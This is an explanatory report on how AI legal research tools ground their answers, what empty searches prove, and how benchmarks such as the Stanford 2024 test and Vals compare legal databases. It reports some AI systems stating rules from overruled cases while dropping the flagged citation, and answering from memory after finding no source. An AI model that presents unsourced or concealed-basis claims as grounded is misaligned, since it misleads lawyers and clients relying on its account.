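| It holds this | The whole opinion, including the footnotes and the question the court had to decide | "The court refused to overturn the denial of a preliminary injunction, because UpCodes was likely to show fair use." |
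| No later reversal was found | The docket and later decisions, or a citator, up to a stated date | "The docket and CourtListener showed no reversal on the date of this search." |
| It binds this court | The opinion's precedential label and the rules on which courts must follow it | "Federal trial judges in Philadelphia must follow this decision." |
| Nothing contrary was found | The relevant results of searches in named collections | "No contrary precedent turned up in CourtListener, which lacks some decisions." |
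| This is the law | All of the above, plus the statutes and regulations in force | "On these sources, posting a standard that a city has made law is probably fair use here." |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from Free Law Project, describes four mistakes and how to catch each one. Citation Lookup, a free tool on CourtListener, catches a case that does not exist. A careful read catches a real case that does not support the point. A commercial citator catches a case that a court has overturned or set aside, and Free Law Project is building a free one. The fourth mistake is a weak argument, such as a needless concession, which can hurt the client even if the brief describes every case accurately. Checking the cases won't reveal this mistake, so catching it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

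A single brief can contain several of these mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit found seven invented citations in a lawyer's brief, along with quotations and propositions wrongly attributed to real cases. Citation Lookup would have caught the invented citations but missed the wrong attributions.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. Free Law Project's tool for developers compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find. *Jones v. Gelb*, a 2017 First Circuit decision, is real, but McAlister (2021), in *Missing Decisions*, could not find it on Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law. Only PACER had it. After a failed lookup, an AI system can truthfully say only that the collection it searched has no match.

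To quote a decision correctly, a system needs to know which opinion the words come from. *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* includes dissents by Thomas and Ginsburg, and a system could copy a sentence from Thomas's dissent exactly but wrongly present it as the Court's view.

Stating what a court held is a stronger claim, and summaries often get it wrong. On the day of the *UpCodes* ruling, Law360 reported that the court had ruled the posting a fair use that did not infringe ASTM's copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v UpCodes Inc* (2026) gives the narrower holding, which concerned only the preliminary injunction. A startup that read only the Law360 report might think the question was settled.

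*GroundEval* (2026), a test of AI agents, offers a useful standard for claims about whether a decision was later reversed. One of its questions asks whether anyone wrote a postmortem after a particular incident. An agent that answers "no" must be correct and must also have looked in the places where the document would have been. For a court decision, those places include the docket, where a petition for rehearing would appear, and the later rulings of the same court and the Supreme Court. A citator does much of this searching, though citators make mistakes too.

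Whether a decision binds a court depends partly on facts outside the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) notes that the *UpCodes* opinion is precedential, but it binds only courts within the Third Circuit. If a system does not know where the user's case is, it has to ask.

Finding a second case that agrees does not rule out one that disagrees. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press lists the D.C. Circuit's ruling for Public.Resource.Org as related to *UpCodes*. The two decisions agree, but another court of appeals could disagree with both.

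A system can sometimes say "this is the law" after reading very little. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their duties. Only the Court or Congress could change that rule, so a system that has read the opinion and checked for later action by either can state the rule without qualification. Questions that no high court has settled need far more reading, and even then the answer will often be provisional.

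### Wording an answer from a partial source

A system that has seen only a headnote should attribute its answer to the headnote. *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (Wagner, 2013) describes two headnotes by John Chandler Bancroft Davis, the U.S. Supreme Court's Reporter of Decisions in the late nineteenth century. In 1906, the Court said that Davis's headnote to *Hawley v. Diller* had misinterpreted the scope of the decision, and refused to let the government rely on it. Davis's headnote to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) declared that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Chief Justice had said so aloud before the argument, but the opinion did not address the question. Later decisions still cited the case for that rule.

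Wagner, who later held the same job, writes that the Justices' chambers approved his headnotes before publication, and that each still carried a notice that it was not part of the opinion. No judge approves the headnotes that West's editors write. For *Santa Clara County*, an honest answer would be, "According to the headnote, the Fourteenth Amendment protects corporations as persons. This answer relies on the headnote, and the opinion may differ."

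The same limit should apply to claims based on news reports and search excerpts. Law360's headline on *UpCodes* included the words "No Infringement", while Bloomberg Law's specified that the site could keep the codes online "During Suit". A system that had seen only Law360's item could write: "Law360 reported on 7 April 2026 that the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes on fair use. The excerpt may leave out limits on the ruling." Readers then know the source of the account and know to check the opinion for limits.

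Another problem with relying on quotations in other cases is that the quoted case may no longer be good law. In one of Magesh and colleagues' tests, Lexis+ AI described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* by relying on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A system with only *Reynolds* should write: "*Reynolds* describes *Casey* as setting an 'undue burden' test. This answer is not based on *Casey* itself or on a check of whether it is still good law."

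Secondhand sources are still worth using. The builder who asked about steel pipe piles in Philadelphia would find this answer useful: "According to the Third Circuit, standard A252 allows a pipe wall to be at most 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness. This should be confirmed in the 2018 code's edition of A252, which this system could not open."

Training memory is the weakest basis for a legal claim, because a model can recall a case name, a rule and even an apparent quotation with no record of where they came from. The model could write, "I recall from general training, without having checked a source, that American judges cannot hold copyright in their opinions. *Banks v. Manchester* is a case to look up." It should leave out page numbers and quotation marks, since both imply that it has seen the page.

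A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these wordings. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were, and later work that found little and inconsistent hedging. The ordinary software that fetches documents can keep a more dependable record by logging whether each one was a headnote, an excerpt or a full opinion, and it can attach the matching sentence whatever the model writes. But if it logs a paywall's teaser as the full article, it will attach the wrong sentence.

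### What an empty search proves

Lawyers often need to know that something does not exist, such as a decision going the other way. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) allow a system to answer with a flat "no" only when its evidence is complete for a range of material that includes everything the question asks about. Their example is whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. The answer is no if the phrase is absent from a full index of the conference, but unknown if it is absent from the top twenty results of a keyword search. The answer is also unknown if the index covers only the main track, even if it lists exactly the same titles.

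Some legal questions can be settled by reading a complete text. A system that has read all 35 pages of the *UpCodes* opinion can say flatly that the opinion never mentions a particular case. A search of case law in general is less conclusive, but an empty result is still some evidence that no such case exists, and Bayes' rule shows how much.

Let *C* mean that a contrary case exists and *E* that the search comes back empty. Suppose that before the search the probability of *C* is 20 percent. If a contrary case exists, the search finds it only if the collection contains it (coverage, *c*) and the search picks it out (recall, *r*), so the chance of missing it is 1 − *cr*. If there is no contrary case, the search is always empty. Bayes' rule then gives:

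P(*C* | *E*) = 0.20 × (1 − *cr*) / [0.20 × (1 − *cr*) + 0.80]

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 such questions have a contrary case. With coverage of 80 percent and recall of 90 percent, the search finds 72 percent of those cases, which is 144, and misses 56. It also returns nothing for the 800 questions with no contrary case, so 56 of the 856 empty searches, or about 6.5 percent, are misleading.

With coverage of 40 percent, *cr* is 0.36 and the result is 0.128 / 0.928, or about 13.8 percent. The search has removed less than a third of the original risk. Even a search with perfect recall would lower the figure only to 13.0 percent, while doubling the coverage would cut it by more than half.

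The calculation starts from a guess of 20 percent. If the starting figure were 50 percent, the better of the two searches would leave a risk of 22 percent. The formula also assumes that there is at most one contrary case and that the model recognises a contrary case when it reads one. If there were two contrary cases and the search could miss each independently, the 6.5 percent risk would drop to about 2 percent.

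Recall is usually unknown as well. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that working collections can hold 100 million passages or more and change constantly, and that operators of private systems typically have no list of the right documents for each question. Without one, they cannot measure what a search missed. A system that told its user "6.5 percent" would therefore be making a claim it cannot support. It can truthfully state which collections it searched, which terms it used and the date of the search.

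Models don't reliably apply even the simpler rule about complete evidence. Min and colleagues tested three small models on artificial examples. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B answered "no" in 37, 41 and 76 percent of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". They did worst when the text described a partial source without calling it partial, which is how search results normally look. Stating the rule cut Haiku's rate of these errors from 41 to 13 percent, but Haiku then failed to answer "no" in 20 percent of the cases where the evidence justified it, up from 12 percent.

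### Why missing decisions are not a random sample

The calculation also treats a contrary case as no more likely to be missing than any other document, but whatever keeps one decision out of a collection tends to keep out others like it.

McAlister compared the federal judiciary's own counts with the contents of the commercial databases. Of about 34,000 appeals the federal courts of appeals decided on the merits in one year, roughly 27 percent were missing from the databases. The likely cause is how courts label their decisions. Courts release "opinions" free, and the databases collect them, but a decision labeled a "judgment" may stay behind PACER's paywall, and the database companies did not routinely pay to retrieve it. The missing decisions appeared to come disproportionately from appeals by people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens.

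*Jones v. Gelb* was one of the decisions missing from the databases. Antonio Jones alleged that a prison officor had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in full restraints. The First Circuit let his claim go forward, citing rulings from other circuits. Fewer than 5 percent of appeals in his category ended in reversal that year, so this is the kind of decision that the next prisoner's lawyer would most want. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a reply to McAlister, points out that the study relied on summary tables and left out the Federal Circuit. McAlister's counts also date from 2019, and the databases may have filled some gaps since.

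Uneven gaps make an average coverage figure misleading. Suppose a collection holds 80 percent of all decisions but only 40 percent of those in prisoners' appeals. If a search on a prisoner's question finds nothing, the risk that it missed a relevant decision is 13.8 percent, but a system that used the overall figure would calculate 6.5 percent.

Immigration appeals have a similar gap. A 2017 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, describes a study by Kagan, Gill and Marouf that found many of these decisions missing from both Westlaw and Lexis, with many more missing from Westlaw. The review adds that the Justice Department has every decision on file. The government's lawyers can therefore see decisions that an immigrant's lawyer, relying on a database, cannot.

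Privacy rules can remove a subject almost entirely from a legal database. *Dark Law* (2019), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, identified three binding Michigan decisions on protection orders that were missing from Westlaw. The state court had kept them off its website because of a federal privacy statute, and Westlaw omitted them as a result. Westlaw filled the gap a week after the post. Until then, a Westlaw search could not find these decisions, so an empty result was no evidence that they didn't exist.

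A collection may also omit the laws of a whole level of government. *GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public-law exams, found that a collection of federal statutes could supply at most 54.2 percent of the provisions cited in the reference solutions. Adding Bavaria's statutes raised the limit to 91.3 percent. Models did not consistently write better essays with the fuller collection, but "no provision was found" would be a much stronger claim after a search of it.

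When a database's gaps are selective, a system can sometimes make a narrower claim more firmly. According to the Jotwell review, Westlaw and Lexis include all the federal appeals decisions that courts designate as published, which are the binding ones. If coverage of binding decisions is 99 percent and recall is 90 percent, an empty search reduces the 20 percent risk to 2.7 percent. A system with access to such a database could therefore say fairly firmly that it found no contrary binding precedent, but much less firmly that it found no contrary decision of any kind.

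### Whether qualified answers are useful

One objection is that people don't want legal answers full of qualifications. A tenant with a hearing on Friday needs to know what to do, and a lawyer who sees "not checked" after every sentence will soon stop noticing it. Caution can also lead a model to withhold correct answers. When Min and colleagues told models to answer "unknown" when in doubt, Qwen withheld 31 percent of the "no" answers that the evidence justified, compared with 13 percent when the researchers only explained the rule.

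The objection holds against blanket warnings such as "AI can make mistakes," which apply to every answer and don't indicate where an error might be. A qualification that names the missing document is more useful, because the builder who learns that the wall thickness comes from a judge's description knows to check A252 before ordering pipe. Lawyers give clients this kind of information when they list what they have reviewed and what they have assumed.

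Studies of users suggest that the form of a warning affects how people respond. *U-Lens* (2026) summarises research in which expressing uncertainty in words changed how much people trusted AI answers, how much they relied on them and how well they performed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more, while marking it on the relations between parts of an answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches.

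The drop in checking is a concern for answers that carefully list what the system read, since a reader may assume that somebody has already done the checking. A short note beside the claim it limits, with a link to the unread source, seems less likely to have this effect than a long list at the end. The experiment did not test notes about access, so this is a guess.

Models also need help to qualify their answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on fire-safety regulations, found that models with incomplete context frequently gave unsupported answers when they should have abstained. Training can probably reduce this error. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and Wang (2026) trained models to score other models' answers to legal questions with noisy or insufficient documents. The best version outperformed the baseline by up to 25.6 percentage points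 at judging such answers. A developer could use such a scorer to reward a system for stating that its documents are insufficient.

### Whether readers take "grounded" to mean "true"

Another objection is that readers without legal training could easily assume that a grounded answer is true. Fortune (2026) described "grounding" as Anthropic's answer to hallucination, with Claude drawing on "live, verified sources" such as Westlaw and CourtListener. A real opinion from such a source may still have been overruled or come from another state.

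Citations encourage trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust further. People trusted answers less when the citations were random, so readers can notice some bad sources. But a random citation is easier to spot than a relevant case that relies on an overruled one, and few tenants would know that *Reynolds* depends on *Casey*.

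Developers can avoid part of the problem by having the system describe its support directly, as in "page 14 of the opinion says this", instead of calling an answer "grounded". "No reversal was found" is harder to fix because it sounds so much like "this is still good law". If the system lists where it searched and the dates, a lawyer can see what remains to be done, but a tenant may still be reassured.

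The system should tell the tenant the practical consequence: "A later decision could change this answer, and this search might have missed it. Ask a legal aid lawyer before you rely on it." The warning is truthful, but it helps only a tenant who can reach a legal aid lawyer before the hearing.

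## Do licensed databases make AI answers more accurate?

AI products that search a legal collection have cited better sources than a general assistant. In 2024 they also hallucinated less than a model answering without a search. Neither result shows that Westlaw or Lexis content was the reason, because the systems also differed in their models, search software and instructions.

A licensed database could make AI answers more accurate by supplying decisions that free collections lack, or by adding headnotes, commentary and citator flags. Both benefits are lost if the model misreads the search results, which happened often in the best-known test.

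### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions on 22 March 2024 and ran almost all of them after that date. This kept them from picking questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar-exam practice material. Another 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

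The researchers pasted each question by hand into one LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters. They also put the questions to GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, without a database or web search. They told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Three people graded the answers, and a fourth regraded a sample of 48 without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched 85 percent of the time.

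| Product | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, codes, agency decisions, treatises and practice guides | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations, headnotes and citator data | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Practice guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

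An answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or is correct but has no citations. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a law librarian's review of studies published on LLRX, reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions.

Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool both had access, in principle, to every document needed to answer the questions, yet the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often. The researchers compared the documents each product retrieved with what it wrote. They found that poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20 percent of those from Westlaw, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28 percent of Lexis's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

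Some of the reasoning errors were basic, including two that a larger collection would not have prevented. The Westlaw tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. The tool also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the U.S. Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

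Citator data may even have made some errors harder to catch. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had no warning that the rule was bad. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the sentence first and then left out any citation that KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, had marked with a red flag.

Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing its 33 percent hallucination rate with GPT-4's 43 percent is the study's closest test of one model with and without a legal database. The gap is uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval of 1 to 19 points based on 202 questions. The instruction not to hedge may also have led GPT-4 to guess where it would otherwise have declined. Excluding incomplete answers, 44 percent of the Westlaw tool's answers were hallucinated, compared with 21 percent for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues concluded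 that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The researchers deliberately used hard questions to test advertising that promised answers free of hallucinations, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers got false answers in ordinary use.

### The dispute over which product to test

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, which it sold to law firms but did not offer for research. The first release of the study therefore covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which was a weak basis for judging Westlaw because it searches no court decisions. The researchers defended their approach by pointing out that Thomson Reuters promoted Practical Law for "all major practice areas" and that several university libraries described the tool as part of Westlaw.

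The company granted access after the first release, and the researchers ran the Westlaw tool in late May 2024. It gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones. Ask Practical Law AI, which had only practice guides, mostly failed to give a complete answer, while the Westlaw tool, which had the case law, attempted more. Since both products came from one publisher, the comparison gives a hint of how the collection affects the answers, but the products may have differed in other ways too.

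LexisNexis released a second version of its assistant soon after the test, and both publishers now sell newer products. General assistants have changed at least as much, and they now routinely search the web, which GPT-4 could not do in the study.

Thomson Reuters has also launched its own language model, Thomson, which it describes as purpose-built for legal, tax and regulatory work (Thomson Reuters, 2026). LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters Builds Its Own AI Brain* (2026) reports that the company trained the model on its professional information. This makes the value of a database harder to measure, because a model trained on a publisher's content may still benefit from that content when database search is switched off. Legaltech News' *Thomson Reuters Provides Benchmarking Data for Forthcoming LLM* (2026) reports that the company compared Thomson with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,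 but a comparison of models does not measure what Westlaw adds to any of them.

### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI-testing company Vals AI, compares ChatGPT with practising lawyers and with three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Six large law firms helped write 200 questions with model answers, and Vals later dropped one faulty question. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't include generative AI. Vals collected the AI answers in July 2025, submitting each question at least three times.

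At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. They gave up to three points for accuracy, three for the quality of the cited sources and two for presentation. Vals weighted these at 50, 40 and 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers whose answers were graded scored 69 percent.

The legal products averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, while LawNext reports 71 percent for the lawyers. The 80 percent score is an average of 2.4 points out of three, not the share of answers that were right. An answer could earn two points by reaching the right conclusion with a minor error or omission. The average would be 80 percent if 40 percent of answers earned three points and the rest earned two, with every conclusion correct, or if 80 percent earned three and the rest earned nothing. LLRX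 interprets the score to mean that roughly one response in five contains errors, but that is only one possibility.

The legal products scored higher on sources, with 76 percent to ChatGPT's 70. Vals takes this as evidence that proprietary databases help, even when they contain mostly public material. The gap is small, less than a fifth of a point on the three-point scale. An answer needed the model answer's citations to earn full marks, so a system could lose points by citing a lower court when a higher one had decided the same question, even if it had access to both decisions.

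To keep the products anonymous to graders, Vals removed links to proprietary sources but left links to public ones. This may have made it harder for graders to confirm a good citation from a legal product, or to catch a bad one, so it could have either widened or narrowed the six-point gap.

ChatGPT, which had web search, did better than the legal products on sources in the one category that required the most current information. One question in the published sample asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. ChatGPT found the two states whose rules were still in force, though it cited only an article. The legal products missed some or all of the states. Across the ten question types, ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five and equally accurate on one.

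ChatGPT also failed in ways that a paywall cannot explain. When asked where to find the federal campaign contribution limits for 2025–2026, it suggested the Federal Election Commission's website, although the limits are in the Federal Register, which is free. All the legal products gave the right limits, though a few cited weaker sources. On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it could not find the right documents. It answered some of these from memory anyway, and graders sometimes gave it partial credit. Answers from memory can therefore raise an accuracy score even though the system had no source for them.

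The sample suggests that these questions were a poor test of a licensed collection's value, because the model answers link to the statutes and cases on free sites such as FindLaw, Justia and Cornell's law website. If most of the other questions were similar, the test mainly measured how well each product found and used freely available material.

Several mistakes had nothing to do with access. A California question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" concerned securities, but some AI products answered it as a real estate question. The lawyers understood the terms and scored 100 percent, while the AI products scored from 3 to 80 percent.

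### Publishers that stayed out of the tests

The Vals research report does not cover Westlaw or Lexis. According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. A third large research company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Its spokesperson said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. That complaint has some basis, since Vals used single questions with no follow-up and left out the products' specialised workflows.

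Thomson Reuters had entered an earlier Vals study that tested work on documents, and its product CoCounsel got the top score for summarising them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. LexisNexis also took part but withdrew after Vals had written the report, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Vals let companies withdraw after seeing their results, provided it could disclose that they had.

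Letting companies withdraw encourages them to take part, but it can distort the published average. Suppose five products score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85, for an average of 74. If the weakest withdraws, the average rises to 77.5 without any product improving. At least one of the companies Vals tested for the research report is also its customer. Blind grading limits the harm this relationship could do, but it would not stop a company from withdrawing a poor result.

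Large customers can run their own tests, but the public may never see the results. Magesh and colleagues give the example of Paul Weiss, a law firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, which evaluated Harvey but published no figures. A small firm or legal aid office cannot afford to run such tests. The researchers suggest following the example of face recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests vendors' software. A similar body for legal research could require every product to be tested on the same unseen questions, and publish all the scores.

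### The effect of the model and the search method

Academic researchers can build their own systems and change one part at a time. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analyses eight systems, each pairing word or vector search with one of four language models. The questions cover the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French.

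*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) presents a test set of 317 questions with reference answers that a legal expert checked. Software splits each AI answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could verify separately, and compares them with the reference answer and the retrieved passages. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported claim.

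| Share of answers with a hallucinated claim | GDPR, word search | GDPR, vector search | Civil code, word search | Civil code, vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

All the results in a column come from the same law and questions, so access cannot explain the differences between them. With word search on the civil code, replacing Llama with GPT-5 cut the rate from 45.8 to 8.3 percent. Changing only the search method cut Mixtral's rate from 41.1 to 13.7 percent but raised GPT-5's from 8.3 to 22.0. Systems that search identical documents can therefore differ by 26 points, the gap between GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI in the Stanford test. However, the biggest differences here involve small models that a legal publisher would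 be unlikely to use. The largest gap between the two GPT models was 16 points.

Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. With word search, GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer about the GDPR and 7.5 per answer about the civil code, and it hallucinated 1.5 and 1.2 percent of them, respectively. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer would be 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24 percent, for the GDPR, and 1 − 0.988^7.5, or about 9 percent, for the civil code. The observed shares of answers with at least one hallucination were 20.1 and 8.3 percent. Most of the difference between the two laws therefore comes from the number of claims per answer, since the error rate per claim was similar. The Westlaw tool's 350-word answers probably put it at a similar disadvantage in the Stanford test.

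Search missed some of the text needed for the answers, even though the collection contained the governing law. The passages returned by word search supported about 82 percent of the claims in the GDPR reference answers, but only about 65 percent of those in the civil code answers. A publisher that buys more documents without improving its search could lose much of their value.

The automatic grading has weaknesses. For GPT-5 with word search on the civil code, Das and colleagues report that 8.3 percent of answers contain an unsupported or contradicted claim, but 16.6 percent contain a contradicted claim. The second figure should not be larger than the first, so the two measures probably come from comparing the claims with different texts. The researchers also found that the checking software had trouble recognising contradictions. These figures are better for comparing systems than for estimating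 how often any of them would mislead a client.

### Tests by companies that sell legal AI

*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of difficult problems in American case law written by Harvey, the startup whose assistant can query LexisNexis, and Snorkel AI, a data company. In one, the model must decide whether the buyer of a company manipulated its business to avoid paying the seller more. Harvey selected problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. One aim is to find out whether access to non-public data helps, but Toulme gives no scores.

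Selecting questions this way could make a licensed database look better than it is. Suppose a web-search system and a licensed-database system each solve 70 percent of all problems, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the problems that the web-search system failed, that system will score zero and the licensed system will score about 70 percent, even though the two are equally good. A fair comparison needs fresh questions, chosen without regard to which system failed them.

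*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced a different test, in which an AI agent receives a client's files and has to produce a piece of legal work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.08 percent of the tasks, and the lowest-ranked model completed 1.67 percent. Every system had the same files and tools, so the gap shows how much the model matters. The results don't show whether research databases help, because internet access was disabled.

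Those scores look low because a task passes only if the work meets every requirement. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the individual requirements. If a task had 35 requirements and failures were independent, a system at that level would pass about 27 percent of the time. A lawyer could still find much of the work useful, so neither percentage alone measures its quality.

Harvey has a commercial interest in these tests because it sells the kind of product they measure, and favourable results could help it win customers. It also trained its own model on practice tasks with the same structure as its agent test. That is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it would make a high score on Harvey's test weaker evidence of skill at other legal work.

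Thomson Reuters has a similar interest in CoCoBench, its test for CoCounsel. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), more than 100 legal specialists contributed to hundreds of tasks written by lawyers. In one, a client sends an antitrust complaint, and the system must research the law and write a memo on possible defences. This is closer to legal practice than answering a short factual question.

*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports results for 50 of these tasks. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, compared with an estimated average of six hours for a lawyer. Experienced attorneys judged its work stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40 percent of the tasks. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, but even the low end would be impressive for eight minutes' work.

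Alexander, a Thomson Reuters vice president, attributes CoCounsel's results to combining an advanced agent with authoritative content, citation checks and attorney involvement. The results can't show how much each contributed, because he reports no score for a rival or for CoCounsel without Westlaw. CoCoBench's citation grades are useful because they distinguish a passage that partly supports a claim from one that doesn't support it at all, and a fabricated case from a real case cited for the wrong point. Thomson Reuters could use the same grades to compare CoCounsel with and without parts of its collection.

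### Whether any test isolates the database

To measure how much a licensed database improves accuracy, a test has to change the database and keep the rest of the AI system the same. The published comparisons only partly do this.

| Comparison | Model | Search | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: legal products and GPT-4 | Different, except perhaps for Westlaw's tool | Present or absent | Licensed collection or none |
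| Vals: legal products and ChatGPT | Different | Different | Legal collections or the open web |
| Das and colleagues: eight systems | Changed separately | Changed separately | The same for each set of questions |
| CoCoBench: CoCounsel and expert answers | One product | One product | One product |

A randomised trial with 127 law students has the same problem, because the tools it compared differed in both model and access to legal sources. As LLRX describes it, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave some students Vincent AI, vLex's research assistant, and others OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval. Work done with Vincent AI had about the same rate of hallucinations as work done without AI. Students with o1-preview wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had stronger students, but students using o1-preview might have avoided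 many of those errors with access to even a free legal database.

LLRX concludes that the advantage comes more from curated legal databases with citators than from retrieval itself. This is plausible, and the Vals scores for sources support it. But Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage are not Westlaw or Lexis, so their lead suggests that a well-organised legal collection helps, not that it has to be an expensive one. The Stanford study tested the expensive databases, but against a model with no documents. Neither study shows how the same model performs with Westlaw and with CourtListener, which a lawyer choosing between them needs to know.

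### One model, one set of questions, several collections

A better experiment would give one version of one model the same questions and instructions, and change only the documents it could search. The researchers could put all the documents into one index and hide those outside the collection being tested, so that the system splits, searches and ranks every document in the same way. Connecting the model to Westlaw and then to CourtListener would change the search engine as well as the documents, because each service has its own.

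Five versions of the collection would separate the main explanations:

- no documents, to show what the model can answer from memory
- free court decisions, statutes and regulations
- the same types of primary source from the licensed database, without editorial additions
- the licensed primary sources with headnotes and commentary
- the full licensed collection, including citator flags

The difference in accuracy between using free and licensed primary sources would show the value of coverage. Adding headnotes and commentary, and then citator flags, would show the value of the publisher's own work. The researchers should also test the model by giving it the correct documents. Any remaining mistakes would come from reading and reasoning, which no database could fix.

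The questions should come from real legal work, with extra questions from areas where free collections have gaps. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that some opinions are missing even from Westlaw and Lexis. The experts who write the reference answers should therefore check court records too. If they relied on Westlaw alone, a decision missing from Westlaw could never count as the right answer.

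Licensed databases could greatly improve answers for some people even if they raise average accuracy only slightly. Suppose the licensed collection supplies a missing source for 10 percent of all questions, and having the source raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 80 percent. Overall accuracy would rise by only 3 percentage points. But if the collection supplied a missing source for 60 percent of questions about prisoners' appeals, accuracy on appeals questions would rise by 18 points. A prisoner's lawyer would then have a strong reason to pay for the collection, though a business lawyer might have little.

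Blind graders would score correctness, citations and refusals separately, after someone had removed database numbers and other signs of where an answer came from. They would need many questions to detect a small effect. Let *b* be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the licensed collection, and *c* the share it gets right only with the free one. The gain in accuracy is *b* − *c*, and for *n* questions its standard error is:

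√([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*)

If *b* is 10 percent and *c* is 5 percent, the gain is 5 points. With 200 questions, about the number in the Stanford and Vals tests, the 95 percent interval would run from slightly below zero to just over 10 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the database made no difference. With 1,000 questions, it would run from about 2.6 to 7.4 points.

Outsiders would need the publishers' permission to run so many automated searches. LexisNexis already compares models with and without its connector. It could come much closer to this design by adding a free collection to that comparison, letting an independent group choose the questions, and publishing the scores.

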